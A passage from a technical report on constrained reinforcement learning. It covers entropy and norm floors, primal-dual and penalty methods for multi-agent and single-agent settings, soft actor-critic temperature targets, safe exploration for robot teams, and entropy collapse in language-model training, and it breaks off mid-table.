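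The multiplier is the rate at which reward falls as the constraint tightens. At a floor of 0.6 nats, raising the floor by 0.01 reduces reward by about 1.1 percentage points. In this example, reward falls faster as the floor gets stricter. The first 0.3 nats reduce it by 9 points, and the last 0.09 nats reduce it by 21.

With the floor at 0.5 and $\mu = 0.72$, the reward plus $\mu$ times the shadow reward (without its constant) is 1.16 in both rooms, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. Under the limit on trips through the left corridor, this indifference meant that training could end anywhere, but here the shadow reward changes with the policy. If the robot drifts up to 90% in room 1, the totals become 1.08 for room 1 and 1.66 for room 2, so training moves it back toward room 2. If it drifts down to 70%, the totals become 1.26 and 0.87, and training moves it back toward room 1. The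 correct multiplier therefore identifies a single policy, provided that training keeps updating the shadow reward.

### Many agents with local information

In practice, nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, and the agents have to estimate their occupancy measures from experience. The algorithm of Ying and colleagues learns both for a network of $n$ agents without a central controller. Each agent has its own floor and exchanges information only with agents at most $\kappa$ links away. It is an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from each action.

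1. The agents act together for a batch of runs. Each agent bases its actions on its own state and the states of agents within $\kappa$ links.
2. Each agent estimates its local occupancy measure by counting its visits to each state-action pair, discounting later steps, and averaging over the batch.
3. It puts this estimate into the formulas for its constraint and its shadow rewards.
4. The agents' critics estimate the future shadow rewards that follow from each combination of states and actions in the neighbourhood. They use temporal-difference learning, which corrects an old estimate with the reward that actually came next and the new estimate at that point.
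5. Each agent updates its multiplier from its current shortfall.
6. It shares the multiplier and its critic's estimates with its neighbours, then changes its policy in the direction that raises the neighbourhood's combined objectives and constraints, with each constraint weighted by its multiplier.

With the last step, an agent also works towards its neighbours' floors, which matters when one agent's behaviour determines how much of the environment another can reach.

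Leaving out distant agents introduces an error. Ying and colleagues assume that one agent's influence on another's transitions falls exponentially with the distance between them, as radio signals often do. They show that the error in the policy gradient then shrinks in proportion to $\phi_0^\kappa$ as the neighbourhood's radius $\kappa$ grows, where $\phi_0$ is below 1 and depends on how fast influence fades. A small neighbourhood can therefore be enough, even in a large network.

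The multiplier update is unusual. A textbook primal-dual method adds a multiple of the current shortfall to the old multiplier, so the price keeps rising for as long as the constraint fails. Ying and colleagues recompute the multiplier from scratch:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\eta}{n}\times\text{(current shortfall of agent } i),$$

up to a fixed cap, with $\mu_i = 0$ if the agent meets its floor. The constant $\eta$ is the dual step size. Since this multiplier has no memory, it is positive only while there is a shortfall. Whenever the floor costs reward, training settles slightly below it.

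In the two-room example with an entropy floor of 0.5, the robot needs a multiplier of 0.72 to keep its entropy at the floor. With a step size of $\eta = 10$, it settles at 84% in room 1 and an entropy of 0.44. With $\eta = 100$, it settles at 80.5% and 0.493. Ying and colleagues also found in their experiments that larger step sizes led to smaller constraint violations and, in one environment, slightly lower rewards.

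### What the convergence proof guarantees

Ying and colleagues measure progress with a quantity $\mathcal E$. It is the square of the largest first-order improvement in the Lagrangian that a policy change of limited size could bring, plus the corresponding square for the multipliers. If the agents know their occupancy measures and critics' values exactly, then after $T$ iterations at least one of the iterates satisfies

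$$\mathcal E = O(T^{-2/3}) + O(\phi_0^{2\kappa}).$$

A thousand times as many iterations reduces the first term by a factor of 100. The second term comes from ignoring distant agents, and more training doesn't reduce it. When the agents have to estimate everything from data, bringing the first term down to $\epsilon$ takes about $\epsilon^{-1.5}$ iterations with batches of size $\epsilon^{-2}$, or $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ samples in total (ignoring logarithmic factors). Making $\epsilon$ ten times smaller therefore takes about 3,200 times as much data.

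A policy with $\mathcal E = 0$ is a first-order stationary point, so no small change improves it to first order, but it can still be far from the best policy. Ying and colleagues note that finding the global optimum is NP-hard in general.

The two-room robot shows how bad a stationary point can be under a norm floor. Suppose we replace its entropy floor with a floor of 0.8 on the squared norm of its two actions, "go to room 1" and "go to room 2". The robot can meet this floor by spending at least 89% of its time in either room. Always choosing room 1 meets the floor and earns the full reward of 1 per step, so the constraint should not reduce the robot's reward.

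Now suppose the robot starts by choosing room 1 only 40% of the time, and $\eta = 20$. Room 2 is the more frequent choice, so the shadow reward favours it, and at this multiplier the shadow reward outweighs the real reward for room 1. The robot moves towards room 2 and settles at about 14% in room 1, where it earns 0.14 per step. With larger values of $\eta$ it ends up closer to 11%, which is an exact stationary point. If it had started at 60%, it would have ended up always choosing room 1. The result depends on the robot's initial policy, and the proof applies to both outcomes.

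### Comparison with MAPPO-Lagrangian

Ying and colleagues compared their algorithm with MAPPO-Lagrangian, a 2021 method that combines a multi-agent version of PPO with Lagrange multipliers. MAPPO-Lagrangian was designed for ordinary cumulative constraints, so the comparison used those instead of entropy or norm floors. One task was Pistonball, a game in which a row of pistons moves a ball to the left. It used ten pistons and limited their total height over time. The other task limited how often the 25 users of a wireless network could transmit.

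| Method | Information | Pistonball: return | Pistonball: violation | Wireless: return | Wireless: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual actor-critic | local | 51.8 ± 1.3 | 0.049 | 3.37 ± 0.11 | 0.19 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | global | 50.6 ± 2.1 | 0.069 | 3.35 ± 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Same, with neighbours' rewards added | local | 48.2 ± 6.2 | 0.218 | 3.11 ± 0.67 | 1.19 |
| Same, with own reward only | local | 41.1 ± 18.8 | 0.093 | 3.15 ± 0.61 | 1.58 |

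The margin over the centralised version of MAPPO-Lagrangian is only 2.3% in Pistonball and 0.8% in the wireless network. Both differences are smaller than the reported spread, and the experiments used only three to six random seeds. Agents with local information did as well as a method that gives every agent the global state, which is the more interesting result. When MAPPO-Lagrangian had only local information too, its returns were lower and varied much more between runs. Ying and colleagues attribute this partly to agents that maximise their own reward at the expense of others. The comparison did not include entropy or norm floors, so it is not evidence of how well the algorithm handles them.

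### More spread is convex, less spread is not

The norm floor's trap comes from the shape of the constraint, so a better optimiser would not remove it. The entropy rate, like state-occupancy entropy and the negative squared norm, is concave in the occupancy measure. This is because the entropy rate is a conditional entropy, which is concave in the joint distribution of the present and next states, and that joint distribution is linear in the long-run occupancy measure.

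Entropy is concave, so if two occupancy measures each have an entropy of at least $c$, every mixture of them does too. The measures that satisfy a lower limit on entropy therefore form a convex set, as do those that satisfy an upper limit on the squared norm. Both constraints require more spread. The opposite constraints, a lower limit on the squared norm or an upper limit on entropy or the entropy rate, generally give nonconvex sets.

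The coin-tossing robot from the previous section shows why. Each of its two opposite habits meets a norm floor of 0.8, but their 50/50 mixture fails it. The entropy rate behaves the same way. A patrol that always goes clockwise around a ring of rooms has an entropy rate of zero, and so does one that always goes anticlockwise. An equal mixture of their occupancy measures gives a policy that picks a direction at random in every room, with an entropy rate of 0.693 per step.

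Convexity allows much stronger guarantees. *Policy-based Primal-Dual Methods for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ying, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies a single agent with a concave objective and a convex constraint. The problem is nonconvex in the policy's parameters but convex in the occupancy measure, and the analysis uses this "hidden convexity". For a fixed multiplier, the Lagrangian is concave in the occupancy measure, so a small step along the straight line from a suboptimal policy's occupancy measure to the optimal one improves it. If the policy class is flexible enough, some small change in the parameters produces that step, so a suboptimal policy always has a direction in which it can improve, and there are no traps like the one at 11%.

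They also prove strong duality, meaning that for the right multiplier the maximum of the Lagrangian equals the best value achievable under the constraint. This requires Slater's condition, which holds when some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin.

Strong duality can fail under a norm floor. If the reward is linear in the occupancy measure, the Lagrangian is a linear function plus $\mu$ times a convex one, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the polytope, which corresponds to a deterministic policy. For example, suppose the car at the traffic light faces a red light half the time, earns 1 for every correct response, and has a norm floor of 0.6 on its two actions, braking and driving. The policy that maximises the Lagrangian obeys every light when $\mu < 1$, which violates the floor, and ignores the lights and always takes the same action when $\mu > 1$. The best policy within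 the floor responds correctly 78% of the time, but it does not maximise the Lagrangian for any multiplier. At $\mu = 1$ the Lagrangian's maximum is 0.9, which is 0.12 more than the car can earn within the floor.

Training under a norm floor is hard even without a neural network. The two-room robot has only one parameter and an exact gradient, and it still gets stuck. Neural networks may add difficulties of their own, but the floor's difficulty can't be dismissed just because training them is nonconvex anyway. Milosevic and Scherf make an argument of that kind for nonlinear objectives, although their framework assumes convex constraints.

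### Which policy to deploy

Even for convex constraints, the guarantee of Ying, Guo and colleagues has a practical weakness because it covers only averages over all the policies that training produces. They prove that, with the textbook multiplier update, the average loss in the objective and the average constraint violation both shrink at a rate of $T^{-1/3}$. But if at most 60% of trips may go through the left corridor, half of the policies could go left 50% of the time and the other half 70%. The average violation would be zero, even though half of the policies break the limit.

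In theory, one can deploy the average by picking one of the policies at random at the start of each run. If the constraint is convex, this mixture satisfies it in expectation. With a norm floor, the mixture may violate the constraint even when each policy satisfies it, because policies that behave in opposite ways can cancel out when averaged.

*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes two practical problems with mixtures. Someone has to store every policy from training, and any single policy drawn from the mixture may violate the constraint badly. Practitioners usually deploy the final policy instead, but the averaged guarantee doesn't cover it. The final policy can also be poor because primal-dual methods tend to oscillate. The multiplier rises until the agent meets the constraint, then falls because the constraint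 holds, and the agent drifts back into violation.

Lu and colleagues damp the oscillation with the augmented Lagrangian, which keeps the multiplier but adds a penalty on the square of the violation. In a small grid world with a cliff, the policies from a standard primal-dual method kept oscillating, while those from the augmented method settled on the optimum. Their proof that the final policy converges applies only to linear constraints, so it doesn't cover entropy floors.

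### The Policy Gradient Penalty method

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, drop the separate multiplier and keep only the squared penalty. In their problem, entropy is the objective and the constraint is something else. The agent maximises the entropy of its state-action occupancy measure subject to $R(\lambda)\le 0$, where $R$ is convex, for example a limit on time spent in dangerous states. Their Policy Gradient Penalty method minimises

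$$-H(\lambda) + \beta\,[R(\lambda)]_+^2,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. By the chain rule, each state-action pair receives a penalty of

$$2\beta\,[R(\lambda)]_+\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial\lambda(s,a)}.$$

This is zero while the agent satisfies the constraint and grows in proportion to the violation. For a single agent below the cap, it has the same form as the memoryless multiplier in the multi-agent algorithm, with $2\beta$ in place of $\eta$, so in the two-room example $\beta = 5$ would leave the same shortfall of 0.06 as $\eta = 10$.

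The penalty's gradient is difficult to estimate because it is the product of the constraint violation and its derivative, and the agent has to estimate both. Wolf and colleagues estimate the occupancy measure once per batch and use it for both factors, then reuse the same runs to estimate the policy gradient. This saves data but biases the estimate. Much of their proof shows that larger batches and longer runs keep the bias small.

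A second difficulty is specific to entropy. The derivative of $-\lambda\log\lambda$ is unbounded as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so a state-action pair that is missing from a batch would have an infinite shadow reward. The unbounded derivative also violates the smoothness assumption in the multi-agent proof. Wolf and colleagues replace $\log\lambda$ with $\log(\lambda+\sigma)$ for a small $\sigma$ and show that the guarantee still holds.

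The last policy is proven to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable entropy, with an expected constraint violation of at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee is global, whereas the multi-agent method is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point. The algorithm takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ iterations with $\varepsilon^{-4}$ runs each, or $\varepsilon^{-6}$ runs in total, so a tenfold gain in accuracy requires a million times as many runs. The penalty weight $\beta$ has to grow like $1/\varepsilon$ because a pure penalty always leaves some violation when the constraint binds.

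*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this result: strong duality and regularity conditions on how the policy's parameters determine its occupancy measure. Wolf and colleagues verify the regularity conditions for policies that store a separate parameter for each state-action pair, but the conditions remain an assumption for neural networks. An entropy floor is a convex constraint, so it meets the method's requirements once the logarithm is smoothed, but a norm floor does not meet them.

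### Grid world and SafeCartpole

Wolf and colleagues compared the method with a primal-dual baseline. The baseline was a 2025 version of the single-agent algorithm by Ying, Guo and colleagues, with the textbook multiplier update. They did not test the 2023 multi-agent algorithm. They tried seven values each for the baseline's policy step size, multiplier step size and momentum, and reported the best configuration.

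The grid world has four holes in the middle. Time in a hole has a cost of 50 and time elsewhere has a cost of −0.001. The total cost must not be positive, so the agent can spend only about 0.002% of its time in the holes. In SafeCartpole, a cart on a track carries a hanging pole. The agent has to swing the pole up to reach most of the possible states, but it must keep the cart within 2 units of the centre.

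The table gives the share of checkpoints that met each criterion over the last 1,000 epochs of training in the grid world (ten seeds) and the last 500 in SafeCartpole (five seeds).

| Criterion | Penalty method | Primal-dual baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world: violation at most 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid world: violation at most 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| SafeCartpole: violation at most 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
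| SafeCartpole: violation at most 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| SafeCartpole: pole up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

Late in training, about half of the baseline's policies violated the stricter limit. In the grid world, the baseline's policies alternated between satisfying and violating the constraint, and they explored less of the grid than the penalty method's. In SafeCartpole, the penalty method kept the pole up more than twice as often as the baseline, so its advantage in safety didn't come from excessive caution.

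The theory covers only finite sets of states and actions, so it does not apply to SafeCartpole, where positions and speeds are continuous. Visits to individual states can't be counted there, so Wolf and colleagues fitted a mixture of 16 Gaussian distributions to the visited states and used its density in place of visit counts. The quality of this fit limits the accuracy of the agent's entropy estimate.

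The theory appears to overstate how much computation training needs. In the grid world, batches of eight runs were enough. Once $\beta$ was large enough to enforce the constraint, the final entropy was nearly the same for a wide range of penalty weights. Too large a value mainly slowed convergence, which took 2,200 epochs with $\beta = 0.005$ and 10,000 with $\beta = 100$.

A suitable $\beta$ still depends on the units of the constraint. When Wolf and colleagues lowered the value the constraint assigned to a hole from 50 to 2, they needed weights about 25 times larger to get similar results. A designer therefore has to try several values, as with the weight on an entropy bonus. The search is easier, though, because a violation that persists late in training is a sign that $\beta$ is too small.

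## Lower limits on entropy: keeping agents exploring

An entropy floor lowers reward when agents would have found the best policy without it, but it can raise reward when training would otherwise stop at a poor policy. Ying and colleagues saw one case of each in their 2023 experiments. They set a floor on the entropy of the states each agent visited and trained the agents with the primal-dual actor-critic method from the previous section. They chose the hyperparameters for each setting by random search and, as in the comparison with MAPPO-Lagrangian, ran only three to six random seeds, which is enough to show trends but not small differences.

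### Ten agents in a line

In the simpler environment, ten agents stand in a line, and each has two states (0 and 1) and two actions (also 0 and 1). The first agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it spends in state 1, and the others receive 0.1. The last agent enters state 1 whenever it chooses action 1. For the eight agents in the middle, action 1 leads to state 1 with certainty if the next agent along is in state 1, and with probability 0.8 if it isn't. The first agent's state copies the second agent's state from one step earlier, regardless of the first agent's action. Without an entropy floor, the best policy is for every agent to always choose action 1.

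With only two states, the maximum entropy is 0.693 nats, and a floor limits the share of time $q$ that an agent can spend in state 1, just as in the two-room example. If all ten agents spend a share $q$ there, the team earns $1.9q$ per step. A floor of 0.3 would therefore reduce the team's reward from 1.9 to about 1.73, and a floor of 0.5 to about 1.52. Ying and colleagues also found that higher thresholds led to lower returns. The agents started with random policies, which met the floor easily, and then chose action 1 more and more often until their entropy fell to the threshold.

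The first agent can meet its floor only if the second agent spends time in state 0. This requires nothing extra of the second agent, because it has the same floor. Agents that exchanged information with neighbours one, two or five places away performed about equally well. Agents that did not communicate did slightly worse and violated the floor more during training.

The agents compute their entropy from the discounted visit counts described in the previous section. The runs here lasted 125 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$, so 28% of the discounted weight falls after the end of the run. The published formula doesn't correct for this. Taken literally, it gives shares that sum to 0.72 and an entropy of 0.74 for an even split, above the true maximum.

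Nothing in this environment needs exploring. Time in state 0 teaches the agents nothing they can use, so the floor is a pure cost.

### Pistonball

In Pistonball, a row of pistons has to move a ball to the left. At each step, a piston moves four pixels up or down, or stays still. It observes the ball's position and speed when the ball is above it, and otherwise only which side the ball is on. A piston receives a reward when the ball above it moves left and a penalty twice as large when the ball moves right. If the ball stays in one place for more than three steps, the pistons below it also receive a penalty.

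Without an entropy floor, training with ten pistons sometimes ended with all of them staying at their lowest position. The ball still rolled slowly to the left on its initial velocity, so this policy earned some reward. The policy is a local optimum, probably because a piston that rises alone mostly obstructs the ball. With a floor of 1.8, the pistons visited more positions and training escaped this optimum.

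Ying and colleagues tried five thresholds between 1.5 and 2.5. An agent that divides its time evenly among $e^c$ states has an entropy of $c$ nats, so these thresholds correspond to between 4.5 and 12 states.

| Floor $c$ (nats) | Equivalent number of evenly visited states | Effect on reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 | lower than at 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 7.4 | best of these three |
| 2.5 | 12.2 | lower than at 2.0 |

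Raising the lower limit on entropy from 1.5 to 2.0 increased the reward, because training found a better policy. Raising it to 2.5 reduced the reward, because the pistons had to make unnecessary moves to meet the limit, and these moves got in the way of the ball.

The pistons trained with a floor of 2.0 moved almost deterministically when the ball was near. For example, the first piston rose with probability 1 to start the ball rolling, while the second went down with probability 0.83. Pistons far ahead of the ball moved mostly at random. The floor applies to a piston's visits over the whole run, so a piston can meet it by varying its moves when doing so hurts performance little. The randomness still did some harm, because some pistons were still blocking the path when the ball approached.

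The entropy floor also changed how pistons acted toward their neighbours. In one run, the first three pistons lifted the ball all the way up, even though the delay incurred a time penalty. This gave the fourth piston more time to make the random moves its own floor required.

A threshold of 2.0 may not suit another task. Counting visits requires a finite list of states, so someone has to divide continuous quantities, such as the ball's position, into intervals. Cutting every interval in half can raise the measured entropy by as much as 0.69 nats even if the agent's behaviour stays the same, which is more than the difference between a threshold of 1.5 and one of 2.0.

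The entropy floor improved results in Pistonball because it helped training escape a bad policy. Once the pistons have learned to pass the ball along, varying their actions further mostly reduces reward. A developer could therefore lower the floor late in training, although Ying and colleagues kept it fixed.

### A target for action entropy

Many algorithms use action entropy instead, since it doesn't require estimating the occupancy measure. The simplest version gives the entropy a fixed weight, but the right weight can be hard to find. In their wireless network, Ying and colleagues could not find a weight that gave a high return while keeping the total constraint violation below 1.

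Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, can learn the weight during training. The designer sets a target entropy $\bar H$, and the algorithm maximises the return subject to

$$\mathbb E_s\big[H(\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big] \ge \bar H,$$

where the average is over states in the training data. The multiplier on this constraint is the temperature $\alpha$. If $\hat H$ is the current average action entropy, training updates the temperature by

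$$\alpha \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \alpha - \eta\,(\hat H - \bar H)\}.$$

The temperature rises while the agent is less random than the target and falls while it is more random. Like a standard Lagrange multiplier, it carries its value over from one update to the next, so the agent's randomness does not stay permanently below the target.

For the hospital robot, suppose the entropy target at the depot is 0.5 nats, which corresponds to going left on 80% of trips. With rewards of 1 and 0.8 for the left and right corridors, the temperature settles at 0.144. If the right corridor becomes slower and its reward drops to 0.5, the temperature rises to 0.36, which keeps the robot at the target, still going left on 80% of trips. If the temperature had stayed at 0.144, the robot would have gone left on 97% of trips.

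For continuous actions, a common rule of thumb sets the target entropy to minus the number of action dimensions, for example −6 for a robot with six motors. Entropy can be negative here because it is computed from a probability density. If each motor command ranges from −1 to 1, a target of −1 nat per motor corresponds to a uniform choice within an interval 0.37 wide, or 18% of the range. For a bell curve well inside the limits, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09.

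Soft actor-critic's entropy target applies to the average over states, so the agent can act almost deterministically in one state and randomly in another. But the constraint doesn't depend on where the random actions lead.

### Random actions and new places

An agent that tosses a coin at every step to decide whether to go left or right has the highest possible action entropy. After 100 steps in a long corridor of rooms, it will typically be about 10 rooms from where it started, because most of its moves cancel out. An agent that always goes right has zero action entropy and sees 100 new rooms in the same 100 steps.

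Bolland and colleagues compared the two kinds of entropy in Minigrid, a set of small mazes where the only reward is at the goal. One agent used soft actor-critic and received a bonus for random actions. A second received a bonus for spreading its positions evenly over many runs. The third received the researchers' own bonus, for the variety of its likely future visits.

In mazes with a random starting position, all three agents covered the maze about equally well over many runs, because the random starts already spread them out. In several other mazes, the action-entropy agent covered much less than the other two. The third agent also learned to explore faster than the second.

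When Bolland and colleagues added the reward for reaching the goal, the visitation bonuses sped up learning in some mazes but brought no significant improvement with the best hyperparameters. They also had to keep an action-entropy term in both visitation methods to stabilise training, so random actions still help learning even though they cover a maze poorly.

### Entropy before and after the motor limits

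Action entropy can also misrepresent how varied the executed actions are. A typical robot controller draws a number $u$ from a bell curve and then squeezes it into the motor's range, for example with $a = \tanh u$, which lies between −1 and 1. PPO implementations commonly compute the entropy bonus from $u$, although the robot executes $a$.

Suppose the bell curve has a mean of zero. Raising its standard deviation from 1 to 10 increases the share of executed actions that lie close to a limit (within 5% of the range) from about 14% to 88%. The entropy of $u$ rises from 1.42 to 3.72 nats, but the robot now mostly chooses at random between nearly full power in one direction and nearly full power in the other.

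The two entropies differ by a term that depends on the slope of the squeezing function:

$$H(a) = H(u) + \mathbb E\left[\log\left|\frac{da}{du}\right|\right].$$

Near the limits the slope is almost zero, so its logarithm is a large negative number. A bonus on $H(a)$ therefore pulls the policy's mean away from the limits and towards the middle of the range. A bonus on $H(u)$ has no direct effect on the mean and keeps pushing the standard deviation up, however large it is.

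In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained PPO with each kind of bonus and with none, using three seeds for each condition. The two tasks were to make a simulated body driven by 80 leg muscles walk and to make a simulated dog with 38 actuators stand.

| Task | Entropy bonus | Actions near a limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | on $u$ | 71.4% | 13,829 |
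| Walking | none | 29.8% | 16,011 |
| Walking | on $a$ | 18.8% | 15,539 |
| Dog standing | on $u$ | 45.6% | 471 |
| Dog standing | none | 23.6% | 464 |
| Dog standing | on $a$ | 5.3% | 594 |

In both tasks, many more actions reached the limits with the usual bonus on $u$ than with no bonus. Without a bonus, 29.8% of the walking policy's commands were near a limit, mostly because its mean commands were often close to one. The policy had little randomness, and the spread of its commands alone would have put only 1.5% of them near a limit.

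The effect on return was less consistent. The walking policies had the highest returns without an entropy bonus in all three seeds, while the dog had its highest return with the bonus on $a$. Three seeds are too few to say much about the returns, and He and colleagues present those for the dog as descriptive only. They also tried penalising means far from the centre. One such penalty gave the dog almost the same mean commands as the bonus on $a$ but a return 129 points lower, so centring the mean does not explain the whole benefit.

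An entropy floor on $u$ would have the same flaw as the bonus. An agent could meet any threshold by raising its standard deviation, even if its motors always ran at full power in one direction or the other. Soft actor-critic avoids this because it computes entropy after the squeezing step.

### Teams that must not collide

An agent that stands still rarely causes a collision, so a strict limit on collisions can stop a team from exploring at all. Random actions are a risky way to restart exploration. If two vehicles take 20 steps to pass each other in a narrow lane, and each has a 5% chance of swerving at every step, at least one will swerve in 87% of meetings.

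Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* against raising action entropy under strict safety limits. Their method, E2C, instead rewards agents for varied observations and adds this reward to a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian.

When there are few distinct observations, the agent earns a bonus of one divided by the number of times it has made the same observation in the current episode. Over 100 steps, an agent that keeps making the same observation collects 5.2. If it makes ten different observations ten times each, it collects 29.3, and if every observation is new, it collects 100. For more complex observations, the bonus depends on the distance to similar observations from the same episode. Both versions reset each episode, so they reward variety within single runs. Unlike an entropy floor, the bonus doesn't guarantee any particular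 level of variety.

E2C can also apply the collision limit to the whole team. Suppose ten agents are allowed 20 collisions in total. If each agent had its own limit of two, an agent in a crowded area would break its limit at the third collision even if the others had had none. A team limit restricts only the total, but the critic has to process every agent's observations and actions, which becomes harder as the team grows.

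In the main test, teams of six to ten simulated rovers had to reach points of interest, and a point counted only if three or four rovers observed it at the same time. Aydeniz and colleagues ran each method ten times. E2C earned about as much reward as MAPPO without a safety limit and had about half the collision cost. The team limit worked better than individual limits as the number of rovers grew.

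They then used six rovers to compare three constrained methods: E2C, the same kind of algorithm with an action-entropy bonus, and one without an entropy term. When the collision limit was strict, the method with action entropy earned the least reward. Its agents kept breaking the limit, so the multiplier kept growing and the penalty overwhelmed the task reward. The method without entropy had slightly fewer collisions than E2C but earned much less, because its agents never learned to cooperate. With a looser limit, the methods had similar collision costs, and E2C still earned the most.

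*Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in two pursuit games against a learning opponent. Early in training, the constrained agents without the observation bonus explored little and learned to avoid collisions by staying still, so they failed the task. Both versions of E2C earned more reward than the constrained baseline, and the version with a team limit did best in one of the games.

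These results are evidence against using action entropy when collision limits are strict, but they don't rule it out for safe teams in general. The comparison tested the action-entropy bonus only at a fixed weight of 0.001, and a learned temperature might have done better.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues successfully combined action entropy with a safety limit. The limit applies to the average cost in the worst cases, for example the worst 10% of runs, so a policy that is usually safe but occasionally very dangerous does not pass. They tested the method on six simulated walking robots with a speed limit, where several agents each controlled some of the joints. In all six tasks, it stayed within the safety limit and earned more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its cost was slightly higher than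 MAPPO-Lagrangian's in three tasks, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the extra exploration.

A variant that limited only the expected cost also stayed within the safety limit in every task, so the worst-case limit was not essential. The more important difference from the rover experiments may be the kind of danger. Small random changes to a robot's joints partly cancel out over a stride and have little effect on its speed, whereas a single wrong turn next to another rover can cause an immediate collision.

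### The test that an entropy maximiser skips

All these methods assume that an agent with varied experience is also learning about its environment. In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues constructed a counterexample, the three-state environment mentioned earlier.

The agent starts in a hallway and can take one of two actions. Each leads to room A or room B, where the agent stays. "Test" always leads to the same room, so taking it once reveals which one. "Random" leads to either room with equal probability and reveals nothing.

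If the agent takes the test with probability $p$, the entropy of its discounted state distribution is

$$h(\gamma) + \gamma\,h\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right),$$

where $h(q)$ is the entropy of a choice between two outcomes with probabilities $q$ and $1-q$. The first term comes from the time in the hallway and does not depend on the agent's choice. The second is largest when $p = 0$. In any given version of the environment, the test leads to only one of the rooms, while the random action divides the visits evenly between both. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the test gives an entropy of 0.325, an equal chance of either action gives 0.831, and never taking the test gives 0.949.

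An entropy floor is less extreme than maximising entropy fully, but it has the same bias. With a floor of 0.8, the agent can take the test at most 56% of the time, even if the designer adds a reward for taking it. The agent can take the test every time only if the floor is 0.325 or less.

If the two possible environments are equally likely, averaging over them before computing the entropy only produces a tie between the test and the random action, since both lead to A half the time and B half the time. The entropy of visits is the same whether the uncertainty comes from a coin toss or from something the agent could find out.

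Bonuses for rare observations can fail in the same way. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring. At the start, the agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring or keep a display of random digits and colours running. They analysed a bonus that shrinks as the agent sees the same symbol more often. For every run of at least 64 steps, all policies that maximise this bonus choose the display. The count-based bonus in E2C follows the same principle, but the rover task has no such source of endless noise.

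Rewards for information gain avoid the mistake in the alarm example. They measure how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in, and an agent that maximises them checks the alarm for every discount factor below 1. But calculating them requires a list of possible environments and a probability for each, which is hard to provide for a robot in a real building.

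The counterexample concerns policies that maximise entropy exactly in a single run. It doesn't describe training, when an agent may restart thousands of times. A policy that starts out random would take the test in many of those runs, so the training data would contain the answer. The result matters most for an agent that has one chance to investigate something after deployment. If one action would tell it what it needs to know, an entropy floor gives it no reason to choose that action and may even prevent it from doing so reliably.

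### Next-token entropy in language models

Language models also lose variety during reinforcement learning. Developers train them on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The policy gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. If all the answers are equally good or bad, comparing them gives no training signal. So a model that settles on one approach too early stops learning from problems where that approach always fails.

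Cui and colleagues measured this loss in their 2025 paper *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Across 11 open models, 73% of the fall in token entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. Performance $R$ closely followed the curve

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b,$$

where $H$ is the token entropy and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each model and task. Since $H$ cannot fall below zero, the curve predicts a ceiling of $b-a$, which training approaches as the entropy runs out.

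Entropy falls fastest when training reinforces tokens that were already likely. Cui and colleagues therefore restricted updates for the small share of tokens that contributed most to the fall. The better of their two methods raised the average benchmark score over GRPO's by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter model.

DAPO, a 2025 training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, changes the clipping rule that GRPO takes from PPO. The rule stops rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%. The reward for raising a 1% token therefore stops at about 1.2%, while a 90% token can rise to 100%, so the rule restricts unusual choices much more than familiar ones. DAPO raises the limit on increases to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases at 20%. In the developers' step-by-step comparison on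 the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, this change raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 36% to 38%. The complete method reached 50%, but most of the gain came from other changes.

Skywork-OR1, a family of open reasoning models from 2025, comes closest to an entropy floor. Its developers set a target for token entropy and add an entropy bonus only when the model's entropy is below that target. The weight of the bonus rises while entropy is below the target and falls otherwise, much like the temperature in soft actor-critic.

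All three methods act on the choice of the next token and place no constraint on the occupancy measure. In a language model, the state is the text so far, and adding a token determines the next state. Token entropy is therefore the uncertainty about the next state, as in the entropy rate, and its expected sum over an answer is the answer's total entropy. A model can keep this total high by varying its wording while it solves every problem in the same way. It can also explore two different solutions with low entropy at almost every token, if it is uncertain at the token where they diverge.

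## Norm constraints: keeping an agent's actions consistent

A norm floor requires an agent to concentrate its actions. Ying and colleagues proposed it for settings where agents interfere with each other if they act at random, and tested it in a simulated wireless network. The floor worked well there, but the network is an unusually favorable setting for it.

Let $w_i(a)$ be the share of time that agent $i$ spends on action $a$, counted over all states with later steps discounted. The constraint in the experiment is

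$$\tfrac12\sum_a w_i(a)^2 \ \ge\ c.$$

Ying and colleagues normalise the measure here and include a factor of one half, which they omit from their general statement of the constraint. Each user in the network has five actions, which gives the following scores.

| Share of time on each action | Score | Meets $c=0.2$ | Meets $c=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
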